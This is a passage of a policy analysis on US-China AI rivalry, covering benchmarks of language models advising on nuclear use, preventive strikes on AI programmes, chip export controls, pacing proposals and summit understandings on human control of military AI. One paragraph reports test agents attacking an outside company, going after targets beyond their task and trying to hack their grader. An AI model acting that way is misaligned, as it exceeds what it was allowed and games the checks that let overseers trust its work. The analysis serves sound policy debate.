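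The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they chose to threaten or use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. The rate of threatening or using them averaged 31% when a model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to respond and no human answers for comparison.

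The models were also inconsistent, which an officer who asked a question only once would not know. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one.

None of these studies shows what Trump or Xi would do. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the results matter for the staff work that comes before such a decision. A tired planning team that asks a chatbot for options may get a list that includes a nuclear threat and no concessions.

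### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Unlike the other dangers here, it would be a government's deliberate choice, possibly made when there was no crisis. An American or Chinese leader would have to believe that the rival was about to build superintelligence, that whoever had it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that an attack could stop this at an acceptable risk.

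*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both helped to persuade Washington that it was in a race. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any country that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert sabotage, then launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb the data centres or their power supply. Since each country could do this to the other, neither would make such a bid. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) likens MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

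*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the claims that the argument for deterrence depends on. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and must be willing to attack to prevent that. For peace to hold, the United States must also prefer stopping its project to fighting over it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. A country can wait until a nuclear attack has happened before it retaliates, and the threat still works. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is weakest. A government could therefore bomb a data centre that was only training a better chatbot, or wait too long. The victim could also rebuild the data centre or restore the model from a copy, in which case the attack would only have delayed and angered it. Mueller adds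 that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack and so can't credibly threaten to punish it.

In a 2025 working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied when leaders would go to war over AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the AI newsletter Import AI, finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and military dominance, particularly if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last.

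Those beliefs strongly affect how much risk of nuclear war a leader would accept to stop a rival. Suppose a leader considers subjugation by the rival exactly as bad as nuclear war. Attacking the rival's data centres makes sense only if the chance of subjugation, multiplied by the chance that the attack would prevent it, is greater than the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the leader thinks subjugation is 10% likely and an attack has a 30% chance of preventing it, a 3% risk of nuclear war is enough to rule out an attack. If the leader comes to believe that subjugation is 80% likely, and the attack's chance of preventing it is still 30%, the threshold rises to 24%.

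Import AI warns that people who advise governments could help leaders prepare by explaining how powerful AI might become, but could also convince them that an attack was necessary. Officials would have trouble checking such claims. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about rival American and Chinese "moonshot" programmes in which an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. The players realised that they had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable were true.

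Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer some reassurance, because the countries attacked did not have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but decided against it in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. China might not want to attack American laboratories in any case. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans go first and copy what worked.

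Covert sabotage is easier to imagine than bombing, because a government can deny it and stop. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but it only delayed the nuclear programme. A government whose sabotage failed would then have to decide whether to escalate.

China could also slow an American AI project by cutting off its supply of Taiwanese chips. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American laboratories depend on them. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. If Beijing believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, it could blockade Taiwan to cut off new chips without attacking American territory. American export controls may make this more tempting, because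 China has less to lose from the factories closing if it can't buy many of their chips. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a blockade might take too long to stop a project that was months from success, and it would be extremely dangerous. Beijing also has much older reasons for wanting the island.

Two RAND proposals try to make these attacks less attractive without threatening new ones. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. A country has less reason to bomb a rival if it expects to survive that rival's breakthrough.

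### Which route has the most evidence?

The table ranks the four main routes from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Route | Best evidence | Main weakness | Does it depend on belief in a close race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous incident** | Repeated real incidents, including some between the United States and China | The governments stopped short of war each time | No |
| **Speed and delegation** | Fatal errors by automated weapons; a RAND war game | No known case of rival machines escalating against each other | Partly |
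| **Fear for nuclear forces** | Real false alarms; Russian weapons built to evade missile defences | No sign that AI can disarm a well-prepared nuclear power | No |
| **Attack on an AI programme** | Attacks on the nuclear programmes of weaker states | No precedent against a nuclear-armed rival's AI | Yes, along with belief that the winner takes all |

An incident near Taiwan could happen even without AI, because US and Chinese forces already meet there and disagree about whose waters they are in. AI would add drones to these encounters, and doubt about whether anyone had ordered a shot. The pressure to act quickly comes partly from the speed of missiles, which leave little time to respond whichever country is ahead. Believing the race is close adds to the danger because it encourages both countries to deploy systems before they have finished testing them. A country could fear losing its nuclear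 forces to an attack even if the race were not close, and this fear may be worst in a country that thinks it is far behind.

A preventive attack is the route to war with the weakest evidence, but its likelihood could change fastest. It depends mostly on what a few leaders believe, and a single intelligence report that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself could change those beliefs within hours. The risk of incidents changes more slowly because they become more common as countries buy more drones, which takes years and shows up in budgets.

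## Is a state safer staying ahead or holding back?

People who want the United States to lead in military AI mostly argue that a lead prevents war. If better sensors, drones and targeting software convince Beijing that an invasion of Taiwan would fail, it probably won't try one. American forces would fight far from home against ships and missiles that China can mass near its coast, and better software is one way to make up for smaller numbers.

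Those who favour staying ahead also fear that a rival would exploit restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Military software would be easier to hide than a biological weapons factory, because it can run in an ordinary data centre.

Bessent's claim that American models are the best defence against Chinese ones makes most sense as an argument about time. If an American model can find security flaws six months before a Chinese model can, American companies have six months to repair their systems before hackers can use the Chinese model against them. The lead helps much less if repairs take a year. Bessent puts the stakes far higher. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying that if China took the lead,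 "nothing else would matter".

Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to safety in 2024. He argued that a country a year ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first, but a country a month ahead could not. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he called this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He expected Washington to use its position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

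### The case from Beijing

A Chinese planner can argue that China has to keep developing AI because it is behind. The United States has the stronger military, the better AI models and control over the best chips, and it has used that control to hold China back. If AI begins to speed up its own development, every year of delay will make the gap harder to close. An agreement to freeze AI at its present level would preserve the American lead.

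China faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the countries that already had nuclear weapons, and tested its first bomb 14 months later.

Some American writing about superintelligence gives Chinese planners reason to fear for their nuclear weapons. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists want "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each country remains vulnerable to the other even though their forces differ in size. Katzke and Futerman also quote Amodei, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991". Americans see 1991 as the year the Cold War was won, but Xi has told his party to study that year's Soviet collapse as a warning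 of how a ruling communist party can lose power.

This case is as hard to dismiss as the American one, and it has the same weakness. It justifies China catching up, but nobody in Washington can know whether China would stop there.

### The Manhattan Trap, step by step

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race to build it self-defeating.

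An AI lead large enough to put rivals at a state's mercy would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The leading state would also have to be able to stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

One is war. If China knows that an American project could leave it defenceless, it has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this, and reject each:

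- China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to.
- America might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be too big to hide.
- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But then the race would be very close, and America would have no time to spare for safety.

This last point weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead large enough to "cash in" would also frighten China. Spying creates a similar problem, because the US loses its lead if China can steal the American model, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

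The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden leap in ability that gives the system a decisive military advantage would leave its builders little time to work out how to control it, and a race would leave them even less.

The remaining danger is that the US could lose its own democracy while racing to protect democracy from China. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, an official or part of the security services, could overpower American courts and voters as easily as they could a foreign army. The project would also have to be fast and secret, so the public would have no say in it.

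A state has to survive all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, and these chances were independent, its chance of surviving all three would be about 51%.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still race. In one of their examples, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. They recommend an agreement because cutting the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse that decision. They don't think the agreement would need perfect inspection. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The published table appears to swap the 2 and the 0.) With those payoffs, holding back is better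 whenever a state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

### Where a defender of racing would disagree

The argument for joint restraint assumes that Beijing mainly wants to survive. If it wants to dominate Asia, or if its leaders would accept great danger for the chance to come first, restraint may not be its first choice, and an agreement would give it time to cheat. People who hold the deterrence model of conflict would start with this objection.

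A defender could also argue that a decisive lead could come gradually. A country might build up a year's advantage in cyberattack, then in missile defence, then in finding submarines, and control each system well enough. Katzke and Futerman think rivals would see this coming and interfere. The defender can answer that American nuclear weapons would deter them. But Aschenbrenner can't easily argue for a gradual lead, because he expected an intelligence explosion.

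Some people also consider certain bad outcomes worse than others. An American might think that Congress and the courts could restrain an American superintelligence project, while nobody could restrain the Chinese Communist Party. That is a reasonable basis for preferring one government to the other, but it is less reassuring if the superintelligence can overpower Congress and the courts, as the argument for racing implies.

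Most American officials could reply that the argument doesn't apply to them. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology and Hegseth wants better drones, and neither goal requires superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to build it. Their argument works best against people who want a new Manhattan Project because they think the winner will take everything, and those people already accept most of its premises.

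### Falling behind or losing control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from less strict assumptions. They point out that at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. American talk of a race could persuade China to join one and then win it.

They also question whether Washington would use a lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend, and they cite its dismissal of federal AI safety staff in early 2025. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is some evidence against their view.

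Their greatest fear is that both countries will lose control of the technology. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More direct evidence came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, and the agents were nowhere near superintelligence. But it shows that a leading company can lose control of agents it is testing, and more capable agents could do much more harm.

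A government that fears falling behind has a reason to speed up, but it may also want to slow down because it fears losing control. A government with both fears would like to slow its rival instead, as the United States has tried to do by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

### Chip controls as a test

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, describes the 2022 and 2023 controls as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". If the controls work, the United States can keep its lead without rushing its own laboratories.

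The controls have since broadened. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added about 140 organisations to a trade blacklist. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to "impair" China's ability to produce its own advanced technologies that threatened national security, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*. But trying to stop a rival from learning to make its own tools, which factories and hospitals also need, is different from refusing to sell it a weapon.

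Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. When the first controls appeared in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve American technological supremacy. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. The day after the December 2024 controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics.

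American policy only partly fits that account. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best, and as of November 2026 it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. The Straits Times reports that Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, so a shortage of chips is probably not China's only problem. Bessent's explanation is plausible, since a country that has been cut off once has good reason not to depend on the same supplier again.

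On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can apply to chips already installed. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule formally scrapped a broader Biden-era system of worldwide controls, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

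The rule supports Beijing's reading in one respect, because it applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, whether or not the customer works for the PLA. It exempts systems that recommend products and videos, but not a Chinese company training a medical model. American officials would reply that civil-military fusion makes it impossible to separate civilian from military work.

The timing also looked hostile. The Commerce Department issued the rule as Trump set off for China, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. It also attributes the move to domestic pressure on the department after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*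 (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia days earlier over his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company was suspected of diverting chips to China. Washington may have been thinking mainly about a scandal at home, but Chinese officials had little reason to think so when the restrictions coincided with the president's visit.

The meeting went ahead anyway and produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. This shows that Beijing will agree to some restraint while chip controls are in force, though one meeting can't show that the controls are harmless. The controls have probably slowed China's AI companies, but they have also given China a strong reason to end its dependence on American chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of slowing China without speeding up its own AI development.

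### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants the United States to slow its own AI companies and keep Chinese companies slow too. In September 2026 he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking agreement with China. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wrote that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room".

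On 30 November, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a possible law. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of each new model when they began to train it or use it internally, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Amodei would combine all this with chip controls and limits on China's use of foreign data centres.

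Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Its competitors did not have to follow, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Sacks, who now chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made his main objections before the November plan appeared. In August he attacked a proposed testing body that Amodei supported, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies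 would get rules that suited them and kept smaller competitors out.

In September Sacks took a different line, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post. He wrote that their two companies set the pace and faced huge legal liability if their products caused a disaster. He said they didn't need the government's permission or an exemption from competition law to slow down. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

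These objections are hard to reconcile. If the two leaders can safely slow down by choice, slowing down does not by itself give China victory. Sacks could reply that a company can reverse its own decision in a day, whereas a government queue may last for years. His worry about capture is also fair, although a law that covers only the largest companies is unlikely to burden small ones. On self-regulation, Amodei answers that one careless company could endanger everyone, and Google's releases show that one company's restraint does little to restrain another.

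The objection about China depends on how large the American lead is and whether China would slow down too. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If each new generation of models were delayed by a full 90 days and China did not slow at all, two generations would use up a six-month lead. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow too, because its laboratories train on the output of American models and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases would leave the gap about the same. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace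 the US frontier*, also expect an American slowdown to slow China.

These estimates are the best answer to Sacks so far, but they describe a China that still depends on American models. A Chinese laboratory whose AI could improve itself would need those models much less. Amodei's plan also lacks detail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and Amodei, in an outline published 12 days later, did not say how capable a model must be before regulators step in.

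The plan looks worse from Beijing, since it asks China to cooperate on safety while America limits its chips. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after the September essay, the state-run *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers". That charge is accurate on chips, because Amodei says he wants to hold China back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei's fear of authoritarian states getting ahead applies to a pause without China. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

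### What divides the two sides

Analysts disagree about Chinese intentions partly because they disagree about which evidence matters. Supporters of staying ahead point to the PLA's long build-up and Beijing's claim to Taiwan, while supporters of restraint point to China's AI strategy, which is aimed mostly at factories and hospitals. Both can be right, since a government could want to take Taiwan and have no interest in racing to superintelligence. In that case, the United States would have good reason to deter an invasion but much less reason to rush AI development.

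People also disagree about how decisive a lead would be. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the Soviet Union followed America to the bomb. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* points out that being first to the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much being second or third mattered in the Cold War. Mateusz, who worked on the question at Convergence Analysis, Katzke's organisation, argues that even great superiority may not let a country impose its will, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If a decisive lead is out of reach, a race could leave both countries better armed and no safer. Mateusz also points out that AI could be powerful enough to wreck civilisation without being reliable enough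 to give either country control of it. The race could therefore be extremely dangerous even if the winner would not take all.

The last disagreement is over whether China would hold back if the United States did. Sacks thinks it very unlikely, and Amodei doubts that all countries would agree to a pause. China's willingness may matter less for frontier models than either suggests, because China would slow to some extent anyway. But the PLA develops its own targeting software and drone swarms and tests them on its own ranges, so it would not have to slow down if the Pentagon did.

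## Can the two countries reassure each other?

If the Pentagon told its drone programmers to hold back, the PLA would probably never know, and vice versa. Restraint in military AI can therefore reassure the other side only if the two governments find a way to show it. They have reached several understandings on AI since November 2024, but most concern AI in general, and only two deal with military decisions: a 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons, and an unwritten agreement that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

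### From Lima to Washington

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said both leaders had affirmed the need to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary stated the same position, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese news report. No later understanding on military AI appears in both governments' written accounts.

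China had not been eager to agree. Four months earlier, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) pointed out that the United States had already declared in 2022 that humans would take part in all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons, and had made a similar commitment with Britain and France. China would be agreeing in return for a promise the United States had already made.

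By Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the talks had moved on to guardrails for the most powerful AI models. Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think there would be such talks if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. He planned to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether the United States wanted to negotiate guardrails or have China adopt American ones.

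Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first formal arrangements, and the two governments' written accounts of them nearly match. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House says the leaders agreed on. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention an agreement on the term. It also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

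Trump was a reluctant partner, saying before the September meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. Bessent was more open to cooperation. On 10 November, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

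### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. The fullest Chinese account is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone. The American account of the military agreement comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day.

| | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | "any military decisions that SI makes"; "major military actions" | AI in general; nothing on military use |
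| **Role of people** | "involved" | AI "always under human control" |
| **Status** | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi's view of what the two countries "should" do |

Bessent gave three versions of the limit on military AI in one interview. The first applied to "any military decisions", which would cover a ship's gun firing at a missile. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally, as The Straits Times quotes him, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is by far the narrowest, because it requires a person only at the start of a large operation.

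The Chinese wording is broader and vaguer. "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", but Xi applied it to all AI, including chatbots and factory robots. He had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, so its reappearance in Shenzhen is not evidence of a new military agreement. The agreement the readout lists between the two presidents is to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has "safety risks" where the embassy's has "security risks". This is probably just a difference in translation, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

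Trump's own description was different again. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on a technology that "may be too super", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as speaking of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither phrase is specifically about weapons.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent probably didn't invent it, since he was in the room and Xi had little reason to object. China's defence ministry had called in March for human control of all AI weapons. But an American admiral trying to hold a Chinese counterpart to the agreement would have no Chinese text to quote. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military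 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government had explained by 28 November how the rule would work.

As of 5 December, Trump and Xi might meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. The promised action plan would be an obvious place to write down the military rule.

### Why a free promise reassures nobody

A suspicious government judges a promise by asking whether a hostile rival would have made it too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing prefers joint restraint. A peaceful Beijing would certainly promise to keep people in charge of its weapons. A hostile one would probably make the same promise, say nine times in ten, because it would give up nothing by doing so and might slow the Americans down. Hearing the promise should therefore raise Washington's estimate only to 62.5%.

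A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is peaceful, and Beijing then takes a step that a peaceful government would take half the time and a hostile one only one time in ten. Washington's estimate should rise to 88%. In the simple race game, a state needed to be more than 67% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back, or about 86% if it greatly feared being left behind. The step would raise Washington's confidence above both thresholds, while the promise would leave it below both.

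The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent such a signal in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawal was reassuring because a government planning to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep those tanks in place.

Neither country gave up anything comparable in Shenzhen. The Pentagon already had its directive on human judgment, and Hegseth can build his Autonomous Warfare Command without breaking the new rule as Bessent describes it. China can keep developing drone swarms. The United States did make a sacrifice that week when it imposed a new restriction on chips, but the restriction gave Beijing more reason to worry.

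An American law would be a better signal than an interview, because it is harder to undo. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. A law that merely repeated the directive would barely constrain the Pentagon, so to reassure China it would have to forbid something that commanders want to do.

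China could publish a counterpart to the American directive, naming the rank of officer who must approve each kind of weapon. The PLA would then give up some secrecy that is useful to it. Either country could also buy fewer long-range attack drones and more short-range interceptors, which would weaken a state planning an attack much more than one expecting to defend itself. That change is harder for the United States, because it needs long-range weapons even to defend Taiwan.

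One serious objection from supporters of firmness is that the concessions that would most reassure a frightened rival are also the ones an ambitious rival would most want. A sensible first step is therefore one that a government can reverse if the other side does nothing in return, though the easier it is to reverse, the less it proves about that government's intentions.

### What counts as a human decision?

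"Major military action" has no agreed meaning. An invasion of Taiwan or a missile attack on an air base would clearly qualify. Shooting down one surveillance drone probably would not, although a crisis is much more likely to begin that way. CNAS (2022) noted that American and Chinese nuclear command systems require a human decision but that some shipboard defences do not. Read narrowly, the Shenzhen rule does not cover those defences, which are one of the most likely places for a fatal mistake.

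"Launched" leaves the timing unclear, since an officer could approve an operation on Monday and let drones choose their own targets until Friday. "Involved" could mean that a person picks each target, or only that they have ten seconds to veto the software's choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The software would then in effect make the decision, even if a person still pressed the button.

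American and Chinese experts have tried to agree on the vocabulary of military AI through an unofficial dialogue, run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each would know what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a shared glossary. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term missing from the American list.

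China's definitions can also be very narrow. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features, including being lethal, having no human control at any stage and being impossible to switch off. A weapon that a person can switch off would seem to fall outside that description, even if it chooses its own targets.

Even with better definitions, neither country could see whether a human controls the other's weapons, because a drone that a pilot steers looks the same as one that steers itself. An inspector in the control room could watch an operator approve a strike and still not know whether the operator understood what they were approving.

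The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in 2013. A military would keep a record of every attack, including the operator's commands, and share only a short cryptographic code computed from that record, which would reveal nothing about its contents. An investigator who later saw the record could recompute the code and check that it matched. If the record had been changed since the attack, the codes would differ. The method would expose a government that altered its records after an incident, but not one that falsified them from the start. It would also help only if both governments agreed to open their records after something went wrong.

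A promise of human control could make some accidents more dangerous. If software on a Chinese ship shot down an American aircraft by mistake, an American commander who trusted the promise would assume that a Chinese officer had approved the shot. The promise works better if each side can quickly admit a malfunction and expect the other to consider that explanation.

### What an unchecked rule can still do

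Some rules hold without inspectors because breaking them endangers the state that does it. CNAS (2021) reported that Chinese scholars worry about a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow, and that Americans have a similar idea called "hyperwar". A general who fears losing control of his own forces has reason to keep people in charge whatever the enemy does. That reason is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for air defence and drone swarms, where a few seconds could decide who survives.

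An unverified rule can also change what officers practise. If crews train with a person approving each attack and with drones that return home when they lose contact, they will probably operate the same way in a crisis. Staff officers could cite the rule to oppose a war plan that left software to fight unsupervised for days. After an incident, the two defence ministers could begin their call by asking each other who had approved the shot. Liao thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could work through such scenarios together without revealing how any weapon works.

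All of this depends on the rule reaching the people who would have to follow it. American officers take orders from the Pentagon, so they aren't bound by what the treasury secretary says in interviews. Chinese officers can't follow a rule that Beijing has not published or passed down to them. The Soviet Union broke the written ban on biological weapons, and a spoken understanding with undefined terms is even easier to ignore.

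### The agreement that kept ships apart

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. Crews on both sides were manoeuvring dangerously close and sometimes aimed their guns at one another. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use standard signals and give notice of dangerous exercises. It also forbade them to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other's ships.

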